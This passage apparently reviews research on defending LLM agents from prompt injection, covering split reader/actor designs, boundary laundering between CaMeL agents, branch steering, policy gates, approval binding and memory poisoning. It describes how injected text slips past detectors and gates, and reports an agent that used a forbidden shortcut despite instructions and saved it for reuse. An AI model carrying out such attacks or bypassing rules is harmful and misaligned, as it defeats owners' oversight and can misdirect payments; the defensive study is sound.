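### Short hints between two agents

The Twin Agent paper, from a team that includes three of the researchers behind the typed interface, describes a design that allows short free-text messages. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but can't take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that can't read the material. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 characters (200 on AgentDojo), which a detector screens for injections.

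The hints can be short because the Explore Agent can read the Safe Agent's history. It sends only the facts the Safe Agent lacks for its next decision, so it doesn't need to summarise the whole bug report. If the Safe Agent has already found the right file, the hint might give only the input that makes the program crash. Hu and colleagues compare this to video compression, which stores the difference between a frame and a prediction of it.

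In tests on bug fixing, performance depended heavily on how much information the interface let through. Using GPT-5.2, an undefended agent fixed 61.2% of 232 bugs. A strict Dual LLM version, in which nothing passed from the part that reads to the part that acts, fixed none. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and reduced the attack success rate from 97.0% to zero. With the typed interface, tested using the same model on a different selection of bugs from the same benchmark, the agent fixed 45.0%, compared with 68.3% when undefended.

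On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent and 30.9% for CaMeL. Only 0.1% of attacks on Twin Agent succeeded. Completion on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 tasks to 14, but gains in the other three settings offset this in the average. In the bug-fixing tests, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

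Twin Agent has a higher completion rate but loses the guarantee, because a hundred characters is enough for a short command to reach the model that acts. Its security depends on nobody finding an injection that fits within that limit, gets past the detector and gets the Safe Agent to follow it. Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack designed specifically for their system. The attack took full control of the Explore Agent and made it forward text written to manipulate the Safe Agent. Malicious hints passed the detector at least once in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

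Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failures five times each, and the attack didn't succeed again. They conclude that the failures were random, but accept that any successful attack is a security failure. No successes in 55 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of around 5%, and an attacker can submit more than one bug report. Like a hardened agent, Twin Agent relies partly on how well a model resists persuasion. Hu and colleagues also found that allowing longer hints increased both task completion and attack success, so an operator can trade one against the other by adjusting the limit.

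### How a plan becomes contaminated

A CaMeL agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so untrusted content should not be able to contaminate the plan. This gives the agent *control-flow integrity*, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the choice and order of tool calls within a plan based only on trusted information. They found that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together.

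In their example, a user asks an orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The orchestrator gets the applications from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. Neither the orchestrator's planner nor the database agent's planner reads it, so it doesn't affect their plans. But the summary carries the instruction into the orchestrator's request to the notification agent, which treats that request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore trusts the hidden instruction and adds a step that emails the applications to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

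They also prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where one has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent has a subordinate, some request will make it put the data into its instruction to the subordinate. If it has only a superior, it can return the data, and the superior can include it in the next instruction. In both cases, an agent plans from untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to accept such requests, and that flexibility is the usual reason for building them.

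Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and variables holding values derived from tool outputs, which it can't read. The interpreter refuses to send an instruction that depends on any tool output. In tests with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra restriction lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the tests give little evidence of how much either setup protects it.

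All of this concerns contamination within one task. An agent that saves what it has read can also carry contamination into later tasks.

### False values in a sound plan

Even with a clean plan, untrusted content can affect which part of the plan runs. Suppose a program pays a bill immediately if an email lists it as overdue, and otherwise waits for the owner. Whoever writes the email can then choose which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the deliberate abuse of this *branch steering*.

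In one design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the planner writes a program with many branches, and a quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible and where to click. An attacker who places a fake cookie banner in an advertisement can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. The agent is still following its plan, which includes clicking on cookie banners. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because, unlike "send money to this account", "click at this position" has no meaning unless you know what is on the screen.

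Foerster and colleagues tried two defences against their attacks, and the attacks got past both. One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to confirm the first model's answer. When they set the second-model check to catch a wider range of attacks, it raised more false alarms on harmless tasks.

They reply that branch steering gives an attacker much less than an ordinary injection does. The attacker can only trigger actions that are already in the plan, and the attack gets harder with each false reading it needs. Diverting a bank transfer would take several coordinated false readings. A person or a program can also inspect the plan before it runs. The typed interface has the same weakness, and its designers treat misleading but well-formed values as out of scope. They argue that such deception is distinct from prompt injection, though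 they accept that it can make the agent less useful. It could still lead a user to pay the wrong amount, although in the email assistant the policy gate would limit the loss.

### Plans that cannot adapt

Most of the CaMeL agents' failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planner had committed to a program before reading anything. Suppose the electricity company's email says only that the bill is available in its customer portal. An ordinary agent would read this and open the portal, but a CaMeL agent would look for an amount in the email, find none and stop, unless the planner's program already covered this case.

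A fixed plan can also keep running when it should stop. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones. The agent above it had already written its program and did not detect the substitution. The user got a wrong answer that looked complete, even though no attacker was involved.

Foerster and colleagues respond that many tasks depend less on what the agent reads than they seem to. Their planner anticipates as many situations as possible and checks at each step which one applies, which makes the programs long. The average AgentDojo plan had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while their plans for computer use averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. About half of each computer-use plan was fallback code that didn't run.

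Foerster and colleagues report that this approach keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without the separation. The separated agent solved 62 of them within five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. In actual use, the agent would need a way to pick a working plan before running it, because a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent an email. Better planners improved the results, and Foerster and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses for the strongest models, which supports this.

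Another option is to plan one step at a time. Fides, a design from Microsoft, calls the planner again after each action but hides the untrusted output from it. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Fides solved about as many tasks as CaMeL when both had five attempts. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. It used so many because it sends the whole history to the planner at every step.

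Nikolaou and colleagues address the narrower problem of plans that run for a long time and then fail a policy check near the end. Their system finds some of these failures before the plan starts and sends the planner a description of the path that breaks the policy, so the planner can write a better plan. The method treats loops cautiously and can reject some safe plans.

None of these replies covers a task in which the untrusted text specifies the actions. If the owner says, "Do whatever my accountant's email asks," no planner can write the program without reading the email. The assistant could show the owner the email and let her choose the actions, but she would then be doing part of the work she wanted to delegate.

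## Separating the proposal of an action from its approval and execution

When an owner tells her assistant to do whatever her accountant's email asks, the assistant's planner has to read that email. A separated design can still restrict the planner to proposing actions and leave approval and execution to other components. If the email hijacks the planner, the planner can propose any action, but the other components carry out only those they permit.

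### The path of one action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide on permission at each tool call, instead of giving the agent a broad credential when it starts. The model has only produced text until the tool call, which may move money. The paper also distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. A bank token authenticates the assistant, but it doesn't establish that the owner wanted a particular payment.

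The separated email assistant already has three of the four roles in a fully divided design: the planner, the policy gate and the executor, which is the payer with the bank token. The gate can refer the decision to the owner instead of making it, and the executor checks that the gate approved this particular payment before making it. The fourth role is an auditor, which checks the other components' log for problems, such as a payment without an approval.

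The auditor usually works after the event, so it can't prevent a theft, but it can find one that the gate missed and help the owner correct the rules.

The planner can send the gate a typed request, in which it picks an operation from a fixed list and fills in arguments of specified types, such as a payee and an amount. The gate then has no free-form command to interpret, as it would if the planner sent a shell command, which is a line of text that the operating system carries out. Shell commands are hard to check because many different commands can have the same effect, and a gate that searches for forbidden text will miss some of them.

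Bhattarai and Vu make typed requests the basis of Trinity, their proposed design. Its gate applies a function σ to each request:

σ(action, parameters, context) ∈ {allow, deny}.

The context includes the user's identity and labels recording how sensitive or trustworthy the data is. The function contains no language model, so persuasive text can't change its answer. If it allows the request, a trusted adapter translates the request into the actual tool call. Bhattarai and Vu prove that the model's output cannot cause an action that is missing from the list or denied by σ. The proof assumes that the gate has no errors and that every action passes through it, so the result mostly restates the design. The difficult part is meeting those conditions and writing good rules.

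*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind. Its rules can only compare numbers and check whether an item is on a list, which guarantees that every check finishes. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network delay. A sandbox can't replace the gate, because it would let an agent with a $100 limit pay $500 through a payment service it is allowed to use. But the gate can't contain the damage if an approved program has a bug.

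Uchibeke's company also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Of 788 attempts under a permissive policy, 74.6% succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts under the strictest policy did, despite a $5,000 prize. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so the contest shows that the gate could enforce a ban on transfers, but not that it could tell good transfers from bad ones.

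Like CaMeL's policies, Uchibeke's gate checks each request separately, so it can approve many small transfers that together exceed a limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

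### Binding an approval to what will run

Suppose the planner writes a script that sorts invoices, and the gate approves it. If the approval names only the file, a hijacked planner can replace the contents before the executor runs it. To prevent this, the gate can record a digest of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the content changes. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the script and stops if the two differ. *L3M* (2026) combines this check with a rule that no component may both write and run a program.

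Real products have had flaws that let agents act without valid approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action that the agent carried out, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

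A digest catches the rewritten script but not a withdrawn permission, because withdrawing permission doesn't change the script's bytes. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. The service must also confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a customer's support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version, then withdraws that second approval. A system that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8.

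Santos-Grueiro tested this check on coding agents whose owner had withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only that the software's version hadn't changed, all 12 unauthorised publications went through, but none did with the full check. In 11 of 12 runs where the agent had no warning of the withdrawal, it then published to a test system it had separate permission to use. The instructions had named that alternative, so a refusal need not end the task if the designer has provided another permitted route.

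### Using an approval once

An approval also needs a limit on how often the planner can use it. Otherwise, a hijacked planner that obtains approval for one payment can make that payment repeatedly. The usual protection is a single-use token, which the executor rejects if the planner submits it again.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) shows that single-use approval tokens can still let an action run twice, even without an attacker. Suppose an owner approves a $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests it again. If the system records only that the first token was used, it may issue a second one for the same approval, and the owner pays twice. In 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58.0% after a lost confirmation and 46.0% after a timeout.

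Xu and colleagues keep a permanent record of the owner's decision, so a repeated request returns that record instead of producing a new approval. The system also gives each payment a fixed number, and a bank that recognises the number returns the earlier result without paying again. In tests on 282 high-risk actions, this prevented every duplicate. If the bank doesn't recognise repeated numbers, the system can limit how many payments it approves, but it can't guarantee that only one goes through after a failure.

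*Agenra* (2026) is stricter and treats an approval as used even if the tool fails. This rules out a second attempt on the same approval, but the owner has to approve a legitimate payment again after a network error. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) combines binding with single use. Its gate puts each action into a standard form, checks permission for exactly that form, and uses up a one-time permission before anything runs.

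These methods protect a decision after the gate makes it, but they can't correct a bad one. When Xu and colleagues mislabelled state-changing tools as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

Xu and colleagues also looked at what agents do after a refusal. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 after structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. Giving the reason for a refusal can therefore recover some of the availability lost to refusals, although a hijacked planner receives the reason too.

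### Where Parallax and Trinity place the boundary

Unlike CaMeL, both designs let the planner read untrusted material. They rely on the planner having no power to act, but they divide the remaining work differently.

*Parallax* puts its main boundary between two operating-system processes. The agent process contains the language model and the conversation. It can't open files or run tools, and it can connect only to the model's provider and to the second process, called the engine. The engine contains both the validator, which serves as the policy gate, and the tools that carry out approved actions. An attacker who exploits a flaw to take control of the engine can therefore both approve actions and execute them. *Parallax* acknowledges that the design's security depends on this one trusted component.

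In Trinity, a gate decides whether to approve an action, and a separate worker with high privileges executes it. The worker never receives the original documents, only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The gate is still critical, because the worker will carry out any action the gate wrongly approves.

The designs also differ in how they decide. Trinity's gate uses only fixed rules. Parallax has four stages:

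1. Fixed rules settle the clear cases.
2. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier check the requests that the rules leave open.
3. A separate language model judges requests that need more context, up to 100 a day by default.
4. The user decides what remains, and the engine refuses the request if there is no answer within 300 seconds.

This lets Parallax handle requests that its rules don't cover, but the later stages can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other model.

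The Parallax test sent harmful requests directly to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. With default settings, the validator blocked 277 of 280 and refused none of 50 legitimate requests. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate requests (36%). The classifier caused 14 of those refusals. Its training examples were injection texts, and it misclassified ordinary emails and file contents as attacks. A classifier check typically took about two seconds.

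The default result probably overstates performance on new attacks, because the final figures come from tests run after the author had closed gaps in the rules that early testing revealed. There were also no refusals in 50 requests, but the true refusal rate could still be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The three harmful requests that got through were ambiguous, and the second language model misjudged them. That model doesn't receive the conversation, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to manipulate but also means it can't tell what the user asked for. The validator also checks only the command that runs a script, not the script's contents. Binding the approval to a digest of the script wouldn't solve this, because a digest shows only that the script hasn't changed since the approval.

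Trinity has no test results yet. Bhattarai and Vu set targets instead, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate requests blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task completion.

### A test of all four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system with a planner, gate, executor and auditor for an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. The planner can submit a shell command or a typed request. The gate applies 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", where "ask" means a person must approve the action. The executor checks the digest again before running anything and marks the approval as used.

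Jing assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's output. The attacker can disguise commands, make typed requests that look harmless, change a file after its approval, and forge or reuse approvals. The attacker can't change the gate, its rules or the log, because the agent has no write access to them. The study doesn't consider agents that work together, side channels (such as information leaked through timing) or compromised software suppliers.

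The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it differently
- 31 attacks on approvals, including changes after approval and reuse
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file or a log that the gate can't write to

Five of the 122 disguised commands couldn't run on any version of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of the other 117 that the system permitted.

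When the gate asks a human to approve an action and nobody answers within a time limit, it refuses the action. The scoring instead counts every "ask" as approved and executed, as if the hijacked agent had answered for the human. It can therefore overstate how often attacks succeed. It can also overstate how often ordinary tasks are completed, because a task that needed a person's approval counts as completed even if nobody was there to give it.

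Jing compares eight variants and gives main results for six. The other two are a historical control, which doesn't represent a real language model, and an intermediate version of the architecture.

| Variant | Ordinary tasks completed | Effective attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| Typed requests only | 100% | 22.2% (of 18 attacks) |
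| Full architecture | 100% | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with a file check before execution | 100% | 30.8% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 88.9% (79.6% before correction) | 7.7% |

The variant with only typed requests is hard to compare with the others, because only 18 of the attacks could be expressed in that form. With the file check, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3% without it. The check made no difference to disguised commands, which it wasn't designed to stop.

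The 7.7% figure leaves out the 74 openly dangerous operations. A separate "false allow" rate, which appears to cover them, fell only from 31.1% with the text-checking gate to 23.0% with the sandbox. Some of these false allows may be cases where the gate asked for approval, since the scoring counts such requests as permission. In the fault tests, the system refused to act 87.5% of the time.

### How much the separation contributed

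Of the 115 attacks that succeeded under direct execution, the text-checking gate stopped 64, and the rest of the architecture stopped another 15. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. The sandbox's effect is easier to isolate than the full architecture's, because Jing changed only one thing when adding the sandbox but added several mechanisms at once to build the full architecture.

The order of the steps affects how much each one appears to contribute. Jing added the sandbox last, so its measured contribution includes only attacks that everything else had missed. No variant sandboxes an agent that has no gate. Doing so might have stopped many of the same attacks, because the sandbox restricts where a command can write, however the attacker words it. The fall from 98.3% to 7.7% therefore combines the effects of separation and sandboxing. The 30.8% figure is a better measure of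 what the separated roles achieved without the sandbox. The study does not measure how much separation would add for someone who already runs a unified agent in a sandbox.

The figures also call for caution because they come from a preprint by Jing, an independent researcher working alone, who designed the system, the attacks and the scoring and tested everything on one computer. Jing fixed the set of cases before testing any version, so they couldn't be changed later to make the system look better. However, the same cases revealed faults that Jing then repaired, which gave the final version an advantage on them. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence, whereas a determined attacker would.

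### Refusals caused by mismatched permissions

Without the sandbox, the system completed all 54 ordinary tasks. A simulation of the sandbox refused 11 of them. Jing found that five of those refusals were for tasks that only read files, which the simulation had mistaken for tasks that write to them. The real sandbox would allow these five. That left six refusals, or 11.1% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%.

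Jing traces the six to a mismatch between two lists of permitted locations. The gate allowed changes in the agent's workspace and the temporary file area, while the sandbox allowed them only in the current session's working directory. A task could therefore get the gate's approval and then fail during execution. Part of this loss of availability comes from Jing's configuration rather than from separation itself, since a designer can make the two lists match. But the designer also has to update one list whenever the other changes.

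### Attacks on the real sandbox

Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands on the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| The sandbox's tools or shell refused the command | 57 |
| The command needed approval and nobody could give it | 4 |
| The agent itself declined | 5 |
| The command couldn't run in the test copy | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
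| The result was inconclusive | 2 |
| The command ran and had an effect | 5 |

Jing counts only the first two outcomes and the last as proper tests of the sandbox. On that basis, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) had an effect, close to the simulated 7.7%. The match is a coincidence, because the simulation also predicted five successes among the 94 commands, but none of them was among the five that happened. The real test supports the view that the sandbox stops most of these attacks, but the simulation didn't reliably predict which ones.

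Three of the five effective commands deleted files inside the agent's workspace, and leftover test files made the result of the fourth unclear. The fifth deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented. The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. The simulation was based on the assumption that a ban on writing would also cover deletion.

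For comparison, Jing ran the commands again with the sandbox switched off. In 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 commands changed from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. During the first attempt, two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

### Instructions instead of a gate

Jing also tested what happens if the operator relies on instructions. Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a system prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the benchmark's cases five times, for 2,250 calls in total, and Jing used its majority answer for each case.

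| Defence | Ordinary tasks not executed | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
| Prompt only, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| Prompt only, GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 (100%) |
| Separated roles with sandbox | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The models judged a smaller sample than the separated system did, so the two sets of results aren't a matched comparison, and Jing treats them as showing only the direction of the difference. A bigger problem is that the scoring counted a request for approval as execution, even though the prompt told the models to seek approval for dangerous actions. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3% of its calls and asked for confirmation in the other 32.7%, so its execution rate was scored as 100%. If a person had been available to answer those requests, the real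 rate could have been much lower.

The same rule counted ordinary tasks as completed even when the model asked for confirmation, which DeepSeek did in 62.7% of its calls on those tasks. An owner who relied on the model and had to answer that many questions might prefer the separated system's occasional refusals.

The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. The gate always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules. It also makes no model calls, whereas each model judgment cost $0.22 on average.

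These figures measure how well a model judges a command it is given, not how often an attacker could get the model to propose that command, so they can't be compared with the prompt injection rates for the same models.

### Four defects and a log with missing entries

The benchmark revealed four defects that Jing's own review of the design had missed:

- A programming error made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The gate treated the error as a reason to refuse, so the system looked stricter when part of it was simply broken.
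- The log lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once.
- The gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. After Jing added the digest, none of the seven ran.
- Approvals could work more than once. The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse them before the repair and all of them afterwards.

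The first and last of these didn't show up in the overall scores. Jing found the reusable approvals only by using one twice. This suggests that a test should carry out actions and check their effects, as well as record the gate's outputs.

The lost entries are a serious problem for the auditor, which can review only what the log contains. When the processes took turns, the log was complete. With two processes writing at the same time, it lost 9.66% of entries, and with eight it lost 31.32%. A missing entry could also undermine the other roles, because the executor checks the log to see whether an approval has already been used. Jing fixed the problem by making each process lock the log while writing and wait until the entry was on disk. No entries disappeared in later tests with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

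A complete log also gets slower to search as it grows. At 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to less than one millisecond by starting the search from the most recent entries, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two.

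## Memory and shared state as routes of contamination

An assistant that uses privilege separation can keep untrusted text away from its planner throughout one task and still expose the planner to it a month later, if it saves the text and loads it again for another task. Splitting permissions doesn't stop one component from relying on a note that another wrote.

### How content outlives a task

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for text to enter an agent's long-term memory:

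- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The agent summarises a session because it is ending or has become too long for the model.
- The agent turns a finished task into a skill, a saved procedure that it will follow in similar tasks.

An attacker can exploit all four by writing a document that the agent will read, without access to the memory itself. Skills are the most valuable target because the agent follows them step by step. Some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as proven, so a malicious step can become harder to remove.

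Files and caches can also spread contamination. If two agents share a folder, one can act on a file that the other filled with untrusted text. A cache, which stores a copy of a web page or an earlier answer to save time, can keep supplying a false version after somebody has corrected the original. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, add that agents working together forward and summarise one another's messages and may store them in a common memory. Contamination that passed between agents during one task, as in boundary laundering, can then remain after the task ends.

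### One false note, from email to payment

Suppose the owner of the email assistant gives it a memory so she doesn't have to repeat herself. The reader, planner, policy gate and payer keep the same permissions.

1. In March, an attacker posing as the electricity company emails her to announce a new bank account. No payment is due, so the planner proposes nothing and the gate has nothing to check.
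2. That evening, a language model summarises the day's activity and saves the line "Electricity company: account number is now 5512". It doesn't record that the number came from an email.
3. In April, the real bill arrives, and the reader fills in the payee, amount and due date correctly.
4. The system searches the memory for notes about the electricity company and gives them to the planner along with the owner's request. The planner has still never read the attacker's email, but it now has the attacker's claim in the form of the assistant's own note.
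5. The planner proposes paying the correct amount to account 5512.

The outcome depends on the gate's list of payees. If the list contains account numbers and only the owner can edit it, the gate refuses the payment. She keeps her money, but her bill stays unpaid until she finds out why. If the list contains only company names, the gate approves the payment because it names the electricity company, and the money goes to the attacker. No component has exceeded its permissions. By letting the summariser write the account number used for the payment, the designer has given it some authority over payments, probably without meaning to.

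### How often saved text affects later tasks

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. Only the meaning has to survive the writing stage, so a search for the attacker's original wording could miss the note about account 5512.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages. They added malicious text to the result of a single tool call, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five open-source memory systems. The last column gives the results after another model had rewritten the attack to suit each memory system.

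| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with a tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

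The untailored attack made the agent do what the attacker wanted during the first task in only 21% to 25% of runs, although four of the systems stored the text almost every time. A test that stopped after the first task would have counted most of those runs as safe.

The differences between systems come partly from what they retrieve. Graphiti can store the malicious text in full but returns only short facts extracted from it, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the instruction. Existing memories also made the attack less successful. In a harder test with tasks from several settings and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta.

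*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports higher rates than MemoryDojo. GPT-5.5 stored false memories about the user in up to 99.8% of attempts, and a retrieved memory led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. In MemoryDojo's untailored attacks, retrieved memories did so in 14% to 24% of evaluations. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so neither range is a general estimate. MemoryDojo tested ordinary tool-using agents and did not evaluate defences, so its results show how often contamination changes an agent's behaviour but not how many of the resulting actions a policy gate would stop.

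### A shortcut saved for reuse

An agent can contaminate its own memory without an attacker. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes an incident involving an open-source harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. An agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the shortcut for reuse, and the harness's later refinements improved the shortcut.

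The harness was Prime Agent, which keeps successive versions of saved notes and skills, records where they came from and allows rollback (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, *Prime Agent*, 2026). These features help once someone has noticed a bad entry. But Zabolotnii points out that the harness applied its refinements without review, so a prohibited shortcut could influence later work before anyone had looked at it. Its developers concluded that safe deployment also needs narrowly limited permissions and independent checks on saved state. A single reported incident can't show which of those measures would have prevented the problem.

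### Separate stores and source labels

The most direct countermeasure is a separate memory store for each trust level. In the email assistant, notes based on incoming mail could go into a store that only the reader can open, while the planner's store accepts only what the owner has typed. The false account number would then never reach the planner. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory may be more durable than filtering prompts.

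Even with partitioning, a false note from one bill could make the reader misread a later one. Partitioning also keeps useful information from the planner. If the electricity company really changes its account, the correct number stays in the reader's store until somebody moves it.

A source label on each entry is more flexible. The gate could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email, while the planner could still use other facts from the same message. However, summarising can remove the labels. Dash and colleagues found that summarising prompts typically contain no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Even with such an instruction, the model couldn't reliably tell the sources apart.

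Ordinary code can label a summary without relying on the model by giving all of it the label of its least trusted source. One untrusted email would then make a whole day's summary untrusted, including anything the owner said. Summarising each source separately would keep her instructions usable, but the assistant would lose connections between sources. Even a correct label shows only where a statement came from, so if the owner types the wrong account number, the system will label it as trusted.

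### Review and rollback

A system can also hold new entries until a person or program approves them. Dash and colleagues say that agents typically store whatever the model decides to save, without any check. Prompt injection detectors work poorly for this, because a false fact need not contain an instruction or other suspicious wording. The owner could phone the company to confirm a new account number, but she won't do that for every note.

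A saved procedure is easier to test. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model propose limited changes to its own harness, accepts them only after an evaluation, and keeps a record so that they can be reversed. This raised the pass rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But such an evaluation might have accepted Prime Agent's shortcut, because breaking the rules can be an effective way to complete a task. To catch this, the evaluation would also have to check how the agent got its result.

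A change to an approved skill should cancel the approval, as it should for an approved script. Zabolotnii proposes this rule for approved actions. Every refinement would then need a new review, which is safer but would take up much of the time that automatic refinement saves.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the memory, but it can't recover a payment. Somebody also has to discover first that an entry is false and work out when it arrived. If the owner restores the memory from before the March email, she loses every good note since then. Deleting only the false note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can save a record of what it did, which becomes a second copy of the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. A system that tracks which entries came from which can delete the copies and keep everything else, but only if the tracking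 information survived summarising.

### Persona-Execution Separation

*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot system for financial firms that combines separate stores, source records and review. It is meant to let staff change an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) without affecting the work that auditors have to trace.

The persona is in a permissive domain, where staff can edit it freely. The work happens in a restrictive domain, which follows fixed procedures and keeps an audit log. Requests cross a controlled bridge between the two as work orders in a fixed format, and progress summaries come back. Client data and documents stay in the restrictive domain, except for reference text in which a filter has masked sensitive content. A note from someone's personal workspace can enter the organisation's store only through "promotion", in which a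 person approves the note and the system copies it and records its source.

Xi measured contamination in two ways. The first was the ratio

R = re-validation events ÷ persona changes.

A re-validation event is a repeated approval, a new compliance review or the invalidation of a record. The second measure was whether the records of the same task had matching steps, tools, fixed fields and approvals before and after a persona change. The task was to draft a memo for an investment committee.

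In tests that began in August 2026, Xi made five persona changes, ranging from a small adjustment of tone to an instruction to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log. R was 0 out of 5 with each of the five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The task records matched for every model except Qwen, which had no records to compare because it didn't finish the task in any of its four valid runs. The models' free text varied, but it also varied when the persona stayed the same.

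The zero result shows that the developers built the separation as intended. Persona edits have no route to the approval system, so Xi describes the test as a check of the mechanism and says any other result would be a bug. In a separate experiment with coding agents, changing the persona altered the sequence of steps in none of 25 runs. When Xi deliberately connected the persona to the procedure, the sequence changed in all 25.

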